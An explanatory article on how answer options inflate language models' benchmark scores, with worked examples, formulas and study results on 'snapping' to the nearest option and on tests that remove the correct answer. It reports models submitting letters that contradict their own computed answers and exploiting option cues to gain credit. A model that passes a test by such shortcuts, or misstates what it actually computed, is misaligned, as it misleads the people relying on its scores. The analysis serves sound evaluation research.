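They told a model to avoid shortcuts on a set of hard mathematics problems and to abstain if it could not give a valid derivation. Its accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. Correct answers reached by shortcuts dropped from 9.4% of the problems to 2.1%, but properly derived ones also fell, from 41.2% to 35.2%. On a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, the model would score about 13 points lower for following this instruction.

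Reporting a computed answer that matches no option, such as the 20.4, matters far more in practical use than on a benchmark, where nobody acts on the reply. A user who asks which of four pumps, doses or cable sizes fits a calculation may have left the right one off the list by mistake, and may act on the letter the model picks.

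## How picking the nearest option raises a score

How much a model gains by picking the nearest option depends on how far its wrong answers are from the key and how far away the neighbouring options are. The pump item's options are 8, 12, 18 and 27 litres, and the key is 18. The halfway points to the neighbouring options are 15 and 22.5, so a model that picks the nearest option earns the point for any answer between them. This range, the credited interval, allows answers up to 17% too low or 25% too high. In open-answer mode with a 5% tolerance, only answers from 17.1 to 18.9 litres earn the point, a range about a quarter as wide.

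### What sets the width of the interval

A model could also measure closeness by ratio. The limits are then the geometric means of the key and each neighbour, √(12 × 18) and √(18 × 27), or about 14.7 and 22.0 litres. This shifts the limits only slightly for the pump item, but a lot for options that differ by powers of ten. The option lists in this table are invented for illustration, and the key is 18 in each.

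| Options | Credited interval by subtraction | Credited interval by ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 12, 18, 27 | 15 to 22.5 (−17% to +25%) | 14.7 to 22.0 (−18% to +22%) |
| 17, 18, 19, 20 | 17.5 to 18.5 (−3% to +3%) | 17.5 to 18.5 (−3% to +3%) |
| 18, 36, 54, 72 | Anything below 27 (+50%) | Anything below 25.5 (+41%) |
| 5, 8, 12, 18 | Anything above 15 (−17%) | Anything above 14.7 (−18%) |
| 0.18, 1.8, 18, 180 | 9.9 to 99 (−45% to +450%) | 5.7 to 56.9 (−68% to +216%) |

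In the third and fourth rows, the key is at one end of the list, so any wrong answer beyond that end is still nearest to the key. An answer of 1.8 earns the point in the third row, and 180 earns it in the fourth.

Lists like the one in the third row can occur in real tests. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate the wrong options in *AtmosSci-Bench*, the atmospheric science benchmark that Ran and colleagues later audited. The program swaps two variables in the calculation, alters one variable to get a close but wrong result, or draws new values for all of them. If these methods produce no physically valid option, it uses multiples of the correct answer, such as 2, 3 and 4 times its value. When all three wrong options are multiples of this kind, the correct answer is the lowest option, and a model that picks the nearest option will be right if its computed answer is positive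 and no more than one and a half times the correct one.

### Errors that gain nothing

Snapping doesn't help with a mistake that the item writer foresaw, such as dividing instead of multiplying on the pump item. Some benchmark makers try to write distractors that match such mistakes. For *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test covering 285 graduate disciplines, language models drafted wrong options under instructions to introduce "a subtle mathematical error while maintaining the formula structure", and human annotators checked them. Such an option catches wrong answers only if models make that error. The swapped variables in *AtmosSci-Bench* have the same limitation, because a random swap may not resemble any mistake a model would make.

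Picking the nearest option also helps little when the options are close together. If the options are 17, 18, 19 and 20 and the correct answer is 18, the model that computed 20.4 submits 20 and is wrong. A model that computes 18.7 can even lose a point this way, because it submits 19, whereas an open-answer test with a 5% tolerance would accept 18.7.

Picking the nearest option also usually fails when the computed answer is off by a factor of ten. If the options differ by powers of ten and the correct answer is 18, then 1.8 and 180 are distractors.

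The credited interval therefore matters only if a model's errors often fall inside it, and on hard scientific problems they may not. When Ran and colleagues widened the tolerance from 5% to 20% for answers that six models had computed without seeing the options, accuracy rose by only 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points. A margin of 20% on either side is close to the pump item's credited interval, so if the options had been spaced as they are in that item, picking the nearest one would have gained these models only a few points.

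Yet the same study found that models snapped to the nearest option even when their computed answers were far wrong. Such an answer earns the point only if the next option on its side of the key is at least twice as far from the key as the answer is, or if there is no option on that side. For example, if the answer is 60% too high, any higher option must be at least 120% above the key. Large gains from snapping on this benchmark would therefore have to come from questions where the options are widely spaced or the key is the highest or lowest option.

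### A score for 100 items

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-option questions. It computes the correct answer to 60 of them. On 10 it computes a wrong answer that matches one of the options, and on the other 30 its answer matches no option, so it picks the nearest one. Its true score is 60%, but the score it receives also counts any of those 30 picks that are correct.

| Unmatched answers that snap to the key | Raw score | Chance-corrected score |
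|---|---|---|
| 18 of 30 | 78% | 70.7% |
| 12 of 30 | 72% | 62.7% |
| 10 of 30 | 70% | 60.0% |
| 6 of 30 | 66% | 54.7% |

On a 100-item test with four options per item, a model might solve 40 items wrongly and pick the option nearest its answer each time. The chance correction cancels the 10 points expected from random guessing on those items. If 18 of the picks are correct, eight undeserved points remain, and rescaling turns them into 10.7 percentage points.

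In general, let *s* be the share of items solved correctly, *k* the number of options, and *h* the share of wrongly solved items on which the model still submits the key. The corrected score then exceeds the true one by

(1 − *s*)(*h* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

In the first row, *h* is 18/40, or 45%, which gives 0.40 × 0.20 / 0.75, or 10.7 points. The correction removes the gain only when the wrongly solved items, taken together, are marked correct no more often than they would be by guessing. These items include the errors that match a distractor, which are never marked correct. In this example, the unmatched answers can therefore be marked correct up to a third of the time before the corrected score becomes too high. Below that rate, it is too low, as in the last row.

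Raman and colleagues made the comparison in the other direction, raising each model's open-answer score to what it would have been if the model had guessed at every item it failed. For four options, that means multiplying the score by 0.75 and adding 0.25, so the model in the example would go from 60% to 70%. Nearly every model they tested scored higher than this with the options in view, so these models beat random guessing on the items they couldn't solve alone. Snapping accounts for only some of that advantage, which includes the effect of every way of using the options.

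The 100-item example also assumes that the model picks the nearest option whenever its answer isn't listed, but real models often do more work first. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) report in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that models typically solve the problem as if there were no options, then try again or go through the options one by one if their result isn't listed. A successful second attempt also raises the multiple-choice score, without the model picking the nearest option.

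#### Does the guessing assumption ever hold?

*ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuition about training models, offered the same material with 2, 3, 5 and 10 choices. A curve based on the guessing assumption fitted four models' scores well, with an R² of at least 0.94 (1 would be a perfect fit). Including a trivial one-choice version, on which both the curve and the models must score 100%, slightly inflates R². The items also ask for a judgement between candidates, so a model has no computed number to match to the nearest option.

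A model whose score on numerical items falls as options are added could still be picking the option nearest its computed answer. Adding 16 and 20 to the pump item's list narrows the range of computed answers that earn credit to between 17 and 19, so a model that picks the nearest option would also score lower as the list grows.

The *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, published by the Educational Testing Service, supports Lord's doubts about the guessing assumption. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (Frary, 1980) showed that partial information leads to substantially different expected scores under different scoring methods. A wrong answer close to the correct option is a kind of partial information, but how much it helps depends on where the item writer put the other options.

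A correct total can include errors on individual items. In the third row of the table, the corrected score is exactly 60%, but the test still marks ten wrong calculations as right. Those ten errors will mislead anyone who uses the marks to find a model's weak topics or to reward it in training.

Chandak and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement for the small model Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They used Scott's π, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The agreement between ordinary multiple-choice marks and the true marks was only 0.26, and 85% of the mismatches were wrong answers that the multiple-choice test had marked correct. The researchers also showed the model one option at a time and gave credit only if it accepted the correct option and rejected every wrong one. The total score was then about 50%,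 close to the true 52%, but agreement on individual problems was still only 0.43.

### When the gain changes a ranking

Picking the nearest option can put models in the wrong order on a leaderboard, because it can add more points to one model's score than to another's. In an invented example, Model A solves 60 of 100 four-option items and Model B solves 55. Model A tends to use the wrong formula when it fails, so its errors are large, and the nearest option is correct for only 4 of its 40 wrong answers. Model B mostly makes small slips, and the nearest option is correct for 21 of its 45 wrong answers. Model A therefore scores 64 and Model B scores 76.

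| | Solved correctly | Raw score | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 64% | 52% |
| Model B | 55% | 76% | 68% |

Model B wins clearly, and the chance correction widens its lead from 12 points to 16.

This result is partly justified, because a model whose wrong answers are nearly right is more useful for rough estimates than one whose wrong answers are far off. But the number of extra points depends on the option list. If the tester replaced the distractors with values within a few percent of the key, most of model B's 21 extra points would disappear, even though its calculations would be just as good. Widening the tolerance in open-answer mode is a more consistent way to give credit for near misses.

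Ran and colleagues found a reversal of this kind on the 670 *AtmosSci-Bench* items. With the options, DeepSeek-V4-flash beat GPT-5.5 88.1% to 80.1%. Without them, GPT-5.5 led 49.6% to 43.3%. The order also flipped on the 480 items left after they removed the question templates with defective keys. Small errors can't explain the reversal, because GPT-5.5 still led by seven points without the options when answers within 20% of the key were accepted. DeepSeek-V4-flash may have picked the nearest option even when its computed value was further away, or it may have been better at working backwards from the options.

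Chandak and colleagues also saw rankings change on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro when they hid the options. Some open-weight models fell considerably, while several of OpenAI's GPT models rose. Many answers in those tests are words, though, so "nearest" has no numerical meaning for them.

Hiding the options doesn't always change how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on 850 pairs of news questions, with and without options, and they ranked the same both ways. News questions mostly test whether a chatbot can find or recall a fact, so chatbots have little opportunity to snap to the nearest option.

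The models that Raman and colleagues tested differed greatly in how much they relied on the nearest option. Among the items that a model got right with the options and wrong without them, picking the nearest option accounted for 18% in Qwen2.5-14B and 86% in Gemma-3-12B. These percentages don't show which model gained more points, because the models may have had different numbers of such items. For example, on a 100-item test, a model that picked the nearest option on 20% of 30 such items would gain six points that way, while a model that did so on 80% of five would gain four.

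### Several answers behind one letter

Some problems ask for more than one quantity. Li and colleagues merged multi-part textbook problems into single questions to make them harder, but a single letter can make such a question easier to get right. Suppose the pump item also asks how long the pump takes to fill a 45-litre tank. The correct answers are 18 litres and 30 minutes, and the invented options are:

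> A) 8 litres, 68 minutes  B) 12 litres, 45 minutes  C) 18 litres, 30 minutes  D) 27 litres, 20 minutes

A model that computes 18 litres and 36 minutes gets the second part wrong, and its pair of answers matches no option. But only option C contains 18 litres, so the model can choose C using the first part alone and earn full credit.

Suppose a model gets each of an answer's two parts right 80% of the time, independently of the other. It gets both right 64% of the time. But if one correct part is always enough to identify the option, the model submits the right letter whenever it gets at least one part right, which is 96% of the time.

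Ran and colleagues found real cases in which a model earned credit for its letter even though the code it wrote for the same problem got at least one quantity wrong. Some of the difference between the two modes on such problems comes from their strict open-answer grading, which requires every quantity to be right. If the grader gave half a point for each part, the answer of 18 litres and 36 minutes would earn 0.5 instead of 0, while the letter C would still earn 1.

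## What experiments have measured

Two research groups have given models the same problems with and without answer options. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and counted how often the correct option was the one nearest to a model's wrong answer. Ran and colleagues tested six models on 670 atmospheric science problems, but did more to rule out other explanations for the difference in scores between the two formats. In both studies, adding options raised most scores by more than blind guessing would. It is harder to say how much of that increase comes from snapping.

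### 27 models with and without the options

Raman and colleagues tested models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that normally has no options. The models ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's o3. The team presented the questions in five ways. The basic comparison is between one in which the model saw the question and the options, reasoned in writing and gave a letter, and another in which it saw only the question and had to produce the answer. The other three varied the point at which the model saw the options, or sometimes replaced the correct option with "none of the above".

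The team kept only questions that make sense without their options. For MMLU, it also removed questions that broke off without punctuation and questions with two identical options. The grading program first compared answers as numbers. If an answer was a formula, the program used algebra software to check whether it equalled the reference answer, so 2(*x* + 1) would match 2*x* + 2.

The team measured how much a model exploits the options with

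*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*k*) − *A*_FT(*k* − 1)/*k*

Here *A*_MC is accuracy with the options, *A*_FT is accuracy without them and *k* is the number of options. *E* is *A*_MC minus the value of *A*_FT after the adjustment for guessing described earlier. For the invented model that solved 60 of 100 items without the options and scored 78 with them, *E* is 8 points, while the chance-corrected gap is 10.7. With four options, *E* is always three quarters of that gap, so the two studies' results need converting to the same measure before they can be compared.

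A low *E* doesn't rule out snapping. When the same model scored 66, its *E* was −4, even though six of those points came from snapping.

Most leading open reasoning models had a larger *E* than any non-reasoning model. Some non-reasoning models did worse with the options than without them, and the team warns against treating a small model's poor multiple-choice score as proof that it lacks the ability. The option-mode score still predicted the open-answer score well when models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options.

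Part of *E* doesn't measure calculation, because a model can gain points by picking up cues from the options without computing a value that could fail to match them. Most models shown only the options, without the question, still beat random guessing on many of the benchmarks that were written as multiple choice. Most of the scores below chance came from benchmarks that were originally open-ended and had options generated later.

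### How often the key was the nearest option

The nearest-option count by Raman and colleagues covers only the questions that a model got right with the options and wrong without them. The overall share for reasoning models was about 23%. The July 2025 version of the paper gives figures for 18 models, including these:

| Model | Reasoning model? | Key was nearest, as a share of questions right with options and wrong without |
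|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Yes | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | Yes | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Yes | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | Yes | 27.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Yes | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | 21.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | No | 23.6% |
| Mistral-7B | No | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | No | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | No | 82.2% |
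| Gemma-3-12B | No | 85.7% |

The median share for the 13 non-reasoning models is 35%. Size doesn't explain the differences well. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the share goes from 30% at 3 billion parameters to 57% at 7 billion, then to 18%, 33% and 21% as the models get larger. All three Gemma models have high shares.

Some of this variation may be noise. The table doesn't give the number of questions behind each percentage, but the decimals help narrow it down. Gemma-3-12B's 85.71% could be 6 out of 7 or 12 out of 14, for example, while DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B's 20.80% requires at least 125 questions. If the Gemma figure is based on seven questions, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%.

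#### What the 23% can and can't show

A model that always picked the option nearest to the value it had computed without the options would score 100% in this table, because it could get a question right only when the correct option was nearest. The figure of 23% therefore makes it very unlikely that reasoning models routinely do this.

It doesn't follow that they snapped in 23% of the cases, because the count can also include correct second calculations. With four options, if the wrong value had no connection with where the key sits on the list, the key would be nearest about one time in four. The five reasoning models in the table range from 21% to 31%, so coincidence alone could produce figures like theirs. (If the count includes questions whose answers are formulas or words, for which no option is "nearest", coincidence would produce less than a quarter and the observed shares would be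 better evidence of snapping.)

That kind of coincidence can't easily explain Gemma-3-4B's 82%. But if a model tends to make small slips, its wrong answers will be close to the correct option, so that option will usually be the nearest even if the model reaches it by redoing the calculation. A high share therefore shows that snapping to the nearest option would have worked on those questions, not that the model did so.

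Second attempts often turn out differently. Ran and colleagues tested each model three times on a separate set of 436 problems without options. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 91.5% of them in at least one run but only 69.5% in all three, so its result changed between runs on 22% of the problems. GPT-5.5, also without reasoning, changed on 9%. Such changes go in both directions and should roughly cancel when a tester compares average scores. They don't cancel in a count of questions that a model got right with options and wrong without, because that count includes only the cases where the second attempt went better.

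The grading rule may add a few more false cases. Under Raman and colleagues' rounding rule, 18.02 doesn't match a correct answer of 18. If the model then sees the options and submits 18, it counts as having chosen the option nearest to a wrong answer.

Wrong answers could help to separate these explanations. A snapping model picks the option nearest its computed answer, whether or not that option is correct, while a model that has recalculated properly should not end up at the nearest distractor. The version of the paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 examines wrong answers for a different purpose, and reports that the wrong option a model picks often misrepresents its actual mistake. On the pump item, a model that misreads the rate, computes 24 litres and submits 27 would look as if it had applied the rate twice.

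### Letters compared with executed code

The 436 problems come from AtmosCoder-Bench, a benchmark that Ran and colleagues built from 13 textbooks. The model must answer with a short Python program. The grading software runs the program and marks only the number it returns, not what the model writes about its result.

The team compared the formats on *AtmosSci-Bench*, a test from another group that the team hadn't designed to suit either format. It has 67 question templates, each in ten versions with different numbers, or 670 items in total. When given the options, the models followed the original test's instructions and returned a letter. Without the options, the models wrote a program, and every quantity the question asked for had to be within the tolerance. The team ran three of the models in both formats. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B, it used the multiple-choice scores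 published by the benchmark's developers.

| Model | With options, raw | With options, chance-corrected | Computed, within 5% | Computed, within 20% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (reasoning) | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 30.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 88.5% | 84.7% | 53.0% | 55.7% | 29.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 20.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% | 38.3 points |
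| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 27.2% | 29.6% | 21.5 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 19.3% | 21.9% | 20.8 points |

The gap in the last column is the chance-corrected score minus the score at the 20% tolerance, so it already accounts for blind guessing and near misses. On the *E* scale, the gaps range from about 15 to 29 points.

The link between reasoning models and larger gaps is less clear here. The two reasoning models have gaps of about 30 points, but DeepSeek-V4-flash, run with its reasoning mode off, has the largest gap. The team tried that model with reasoning on but left those results out because on many items it reached its output limit before naming a letter.

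A model that codes badly would lose points when it has to write a program, for reasons unrelated to the hidden options. The team therefore ran six model configurations on the AtmosCoder-Bench problems both with programs and with ordinary written working, showing no options either way. The scores differed by about three points at most. GPT-5.5 did 2.7 points better with programs and DeepSeek-V4-flash did 1.4 points worse, so coding difficulty can't explain gaps of 20 and 38 points. The grading software also returned any program that failed to run, with the error message, and allowed up to five attempts, but it gave no second try for a wrong number.

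ClimateGPT-13B, a small model adapted for climate questions, scored 0.8% with programs and 3.7% with written working. Ran and colleagues therefore treat the gaps for the weakest models in the comparison as upper limits. Gemini-3.1-Pro has no written-working score for comparison, but its score with programs was 96.0% on the 436 problems, so it evidently has little trouble writing programs.

The controls don't cover the strict grading of questions with several parts, which must account for some of the remaining gap.

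### What happened on items with bad keys

Wrong answer keys widen the gap between multiple-choice and free-response scores, because a model can pick the letter marked correct without computing the value beside it. A test with many wrong keys would show a large gap even for a model that never made a mistake.

Ran and colleagues used other language models to look for defective keys. They marked a template as defective only if two auditor models both flagged it and two solver models from different developers, working without the key, either agreed on an answer that contradicted the key or disagreed with each other. A human expert then inspected the 21 templates, out of 67, that met both conditions and found that two had correct keys in a different unit. That left 19 templates, or 190 items. For nine of the 19, both solvers contradicted the key.

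The paper reports accuracy on all 670 items and on the 480 items that the audit didn't flag. The first two columns of figures below show approximate scores for the 190 flagged items, calculated by subtracting one result from the other. A computed answer counts as correct if it is off by no more than 20%.

| Model | Flagged items: picked the keyed letter | Flagged items: computed the keyed value | Other items: with options, raw | Other items: computed | Other items: chance-corrected gap |
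|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 89% | 17% | 96.5% | 79.8% | 15.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 13% | 85.8% | 69.0% | 12.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 83% | 10% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 26.7 points |

On the flagged items, the models seldom computed anything close to the keyed value, but they picked the letter for that value most of the time. So in many cases, a model must have submitted a number that its own program for the same problem hadn't produced.

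Snapping is one way this could happen. The wrong options in *AtmosSci-Bench* mostly come from rerunning the key's calculation with changed inputs, so a mistake in that calculation can affect every option. Suppose the pump item's answer program wrongly deducted 10% for leakage. The options would be 7.2, 10.8, 16.2 and 24.3 litres. A model that correctly computed 18 would find no match, and the nearest option would be the faulty key, 16.2. But most of the models' values were more than 20% away from the key, so errors this small explain few of the cases. A model could also work out which formula the item writer used and pick the option that fits it.

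Removing the flagged items reduced the gap by about half for Gemini-3.1-Pro, by 41% for GPT-5.5 and by 30% for DeepSeek-V4-flash. The remaining gap is 12 to 27 points, or about 9 to 20 on the *E* scale. No such figure is available for the other three models because the benchmark's developers published their option-mode scores only for the full set.

#### Is the remaining gap accurate?

The audit could have made the remaining gap too small. Two solver models can disagree with each other because a problem is hard rather than faulty, and removing hard problems raises open-answer scores more than option-mode scores, which have less room to rise.

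It could also have left the gap too large. The team flagged a template only under strict conditions, so a faulty one went unflagged if only one auditor noticed the fault. The scores on the AtmosCoder-Bench problems give some reason to suspect that some faulty templates remained. With the same 5% tolerance and no options, GPT-5.5 scored 90.8% on those problems but only 66.0% on the 480 unflagged *AtmosSci-Bench* items. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 96.0% and 78.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 81.7% and 57.7%. The *AtmosSci-Bench* items may be harder, but an expert had also read and approved every AtmosCoder-Bench problem, and the team had removed those with more than one defensible answer.

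If a question leaves a constant or an approximation open, a model may be able to infer from the options which one the item writer used. One AtmosCoder-Bench problem shows how much such a choice can matter. It asks how far downwind people can smell a chimney's emissions and specifies a set of published coefficients for how smoke spreads. In 23 of the replies, the models used a different published set, and most of those replies gave about 0.470 km instead of the reference value of 0.545 km. The problem has no options, but a model that saw 0.545 on a list might have noticed the discrepancy and switched to the specified coefficients, or it might have picked 0.545 because it was nearest. Ran and colleagues decided not to use the problem as evidence of a limit on the models' abilities, because the published sets are different approximations to the same charts.

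The number of items also makes the result look more precise than it is. The 480 items are ten versions each of 48 templates, and a model that can solve one version of a template will probably solve most of the others. If it always got all ten right or all ten wrong, each template would account for about two percentage points, and a 12-point gap would reflect a difference of about six templates.

### How much of the gap could be snapping

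On the 480 unflagged items, few of the models' wrong answers were close to the key. GPT-5.5 gave a value more than 5% from the key, or no usable value, on 34% of the items. About 9% of those responses were within 20% of the key, compared with 7% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 5% for DeepSeek-V4-flash.

A larger count on AtmosCoder-Bench gives a similar result. Ran and colleagues changed the numbers in 346 of the problems to make 1,730 new versions, and ran 16 model configurations on each version three times. The answer was within 15% of the correct value in only 7.4% of the 10,430 failures.

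When shown the options, however, the models picked the key on most of the items they had failed without them. The share was at least 54% for GPT-5.5, 75% for DeepSeek-V4-flash and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, compared with 25% for blind guessing. These figures assume that each model, when shown the options, got every item right that it had computed to within 20% without them. If a model missed any of those items, more of its correct letters came from the items it had failed.

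The models recovered more than half of the failures, whereas snapping to the nearest option would recover fewer than one in ten if the options were spaced like those of the pump item.

Wider spacing would change that, because some common errors are large but regular. One AtmosCoder-Bench problem asks for the speed of an updraft in a storm. The answer is 0.012 metres a second, but 11 of the 16 configurations gave 0.006 in at least some runs because they left out a factor of two. On another problem, about gravity, 27 of 48 attempts gave exactly half the correct value. The program behind *AtmosSci-Bench* sometimes uses multiples of the correct answer as wrong options. A model that computed 0.006 for the updraft and chose the nearest option would be marked correct if the options were 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048, but wrong if they included 0.006. The paper doesn't break down its results by the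 spacing of the options, so it is unclear how many of the recovered items were large errors marked correct because of wide spacing.

Ran and colleagues saw snapping in the replies themselves, including cases where the model wrote that its value wasn't listed, but they report no count of these cases. They released the models' full outputs, so someone else could count them by comparing the last value computed in each option-mode reply with the letter submitted. This would also avoid the main weakness of the count by Raman and colleagues, which compares a letter from one run with a value from another.

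Other ways of using the options don't depend on the size of the original error. A model whose answer is off by a factor of 50 can still put each option back into the problem and see which one fits, as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on the profit problems in *STEER-ME*. A far-off result can also prompt a model to check its units and recalculate. Both are consistent with the atmospheric science data, where most wrong answers were far off but most of the failed items were still recovered.

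The evidence therefore supports a large format gap on difficult calculation problems, with a smaller, uncertain contribution from snapping. For the reasoning models that Raman and colleagues tested, snapping may account for anywhere from almost none to nearly a quarter of the questions they got right only with the options. For a few small non-reasoning models, such as the Gemma ones, it could account for most of those questions. Neither study supports a single figure that a tester could subtract from every model's score.

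The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which Ran and colleagues tested between March and August 2026. A stronger model won't necessarily have a smaller gap on a hard test, but it has less to gain from seeing the options on problems it can already solve. GPT-5.5 with reasoning computed 97.6% of the AtmosCoder-Bench answers correctly without options, so showing it the options could add at most 2.4 points.

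## Tests in which the correct answer is missing

Testers can look for snapping more directly by removing the correct answer from the list. Suppose a tester deletes 18 litres from the pump item and leaves 8, 12 and 27. A model that multiplies correctly gets 18, which is no longer an option. If it picks the nearest option, it submits 12, which is 6 litres away, rather than 27, which is 9 away. Every remaining option is wrong, so a model that computed 18 and still picks one must have forced its answer to fit the list.

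Alternatively, the tester can replace the correct answer, 18, with "none of the above". A model that computes 18 can then choose a correct letter, and a program can grade the reply by that letter alone. If the tester only deletes the option, someone has to decide whether a written reply counts as an objection.

Both designs can reward bad calculation. A model that misreads the rate and gets 20.4 litres also finds no match, and if it chooses "none of the above", it earns a point despite its mistake. Testers can avoid this by using only items that the model has already solved, as Kim and Jung did, or very easy problems.

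### Deleting the correct option

*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) mainly used addition problems, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4. Each problem had two wrong options, and the prompt told the model to "respond solely with A or B". One version of the prompt warned that the answer might not be in the options, another gave no hint, and a third told the model to choose one option regardless. A reply counted as a success if the model pointed out the problem or gave the correct sum. In a control version, one option was correct.

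| Model | Control: correct option listed | Warned | No hint | Told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 100% | 39.0% | 41.8% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 94.5% | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |

These models are now old, but the pattern is still useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could add, and a single sentence of warning took it from almost never objecting to almost always objecting. Its failure to object without the warning is therefore weak evidence about its arithmetic. A model told to reply only with A or B can't object without disobeying, so a low score may show that it was following the instruction rather than that it considered one option close enough.

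Góral and colleagues found further support for this reading when they replaced the numbers in the options with nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked an option every time. No noun is closer to a sum than another, so they can't have been snapping to the nearest option. Llama 3.1-405B and Qwen2-Math-7B always refused to pick one.

The scores also depend heavily on wording. Llama 3.1-405B objected on 42.5% of the two-digit problems with the original prompt, but on an average of 80% across six similar prompts. It objected more often when told to choose an option than when given no hint, which is hard to explain as obedience. Four models' scores improved by more than 85% when the researchers let the models reason in writing.

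Góral and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models less willing to object. The original Qwen2-Math-7B objected on 99% of the problems without a hint, while the version trained on preferences objected on only 16%. DeepSeekMath-7B's results complicate this explanation, because its rate fell from 92% to 12% after training on instructions, then rose to 100% after preference training.

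People also choose wrong options when no option is correct. Góral and Wiśnios's *When All Options Are Wrong*, an earlier version of the work, describes a quiz with 27 ordinary addition questions and three that had no correct option. The 50 participants were told to choose only from the options, but they typed their answers into text boxes, so they could object. On average they spotted 2.02 of the three questions with no correct option, and 14 people spotted none.

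However, the published counts are inconsistent. If the average was 2.02 and 14 people scored zero, at most seven people could have missed exactly one trick question, but the paper reports 15. The later version also concludes that over 80% of participants struggled with the trick questions. That figure probably counts everyone except the eight people who got all 30 questions right, in which case this 84% would include anyone who only got an ordinary sum wrong. The study shows that some competent adults pick a wrong sum when told to pick something, but it doesn't give a reliable rate.

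### Choosing the least wrong option

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, gave each model only questions it had answered correctly in every ordering of the options, which excluded most lucky guesses. They then replaced the correct option with "none of the above". On the questions from MMLU, accuracy fell from 100%, by construction, to 60.3% for GPT-4o, 43.6% for GPT-4o mini and 22.6% for Llama 3 70B. Showing the models examples in which "none of the above" was correct raised GPT-4o's score to 68.6%.

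In another version, the researchers replaced the correct option with a meaningless string and told the models they could reply "no answer". GPT-4o gave that reply on about 60% of the questions, so it failed about as often as when it had to choose a special option.

Wang and colleagues propose that models often compare the options and choose the least incorrect one, without judging that any of them is right. To check this, they showed each option separately and asked whether it was correct. Llama 3 70B accepted 97.2% of the correct options but rejected only 41.7% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 95.1% of the correct options and rejected 73.0% of the wrong ones. A model that accepts several answers to the same question can still answer correctly if it prefers the right one.

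The paper also reports that models were nearly as confident in wrong options as in correct ones. This finding is weaker evidence, because the researchers measured confidence in wrong options only when the model had already accepted them.

The idea resembles snapping, but the researchers left out mathematics and other reasoning questions. Their items test knowledge, so the model usually has no computed value and the options have no measurable distances. A question in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty. It asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed its basic structure, and the correct option is "a fetus". If a tester replaces that option, a model may choose "an embryo", the previous stage. That choice might be the verbal equivalent of taking the nearest number, or the model might treat the term as acceptable.

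Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such questions before testing 28 models on MMLU, where they had the models write out their reasoning. They used GPT-4o to sort the questions and checked a sample by hand. They report 72.4% agreement with the human labels and a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa adjusts agreement for chance and can't be higher than the raw agreement, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong, and some unsuitable questions may have remained.

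The average score was 73.8% on the original questions. It fell to 35.0% when "none of the above" replaced the correct option, but only to 67.4% when that phrase replaced a wrong one. Stronger models' scores also fell a lot. DeepSeek-V3, for example, dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%.

The drop was smallest in mathematics, at 18% in college mathematics compared with 66% in business ethics. If snapping were the main cause, we would expect a larger drop in mathematics, since "nearest" has its clearest meaning for numbers. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model solving a mathematics problem computes an answer first and can then reject every option that differs from it. In business ethics, it has to judge each option on its merits.

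### Correct working, wrong choice

A low score on these tests doesn't show whether the model had the right answer before it chose an option. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring this in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, where people marked the models' working separately from the final choice.

One test added four numerical options and a fifth reading "something else" to each of 300 word problems from GSM8K. One wrong option was always 5% away from the correct answer and another 20% away. In one example the answer is 23 cars, and the options are 41, 27.6, 24.15, 1350 and "something else". A model that computes 23 and picks the nearest number would choose 24.15.

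In one version of the test, "something else" was correct on all 300 problems:

| Model | Working correct | Chose "something else" | Correct working but another choice or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 97.7% | Can't be calculated |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 16.7% | At least 63.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.7% | 19.0% | At least 57.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 54.0% | 2.0% | At least 52.0% |
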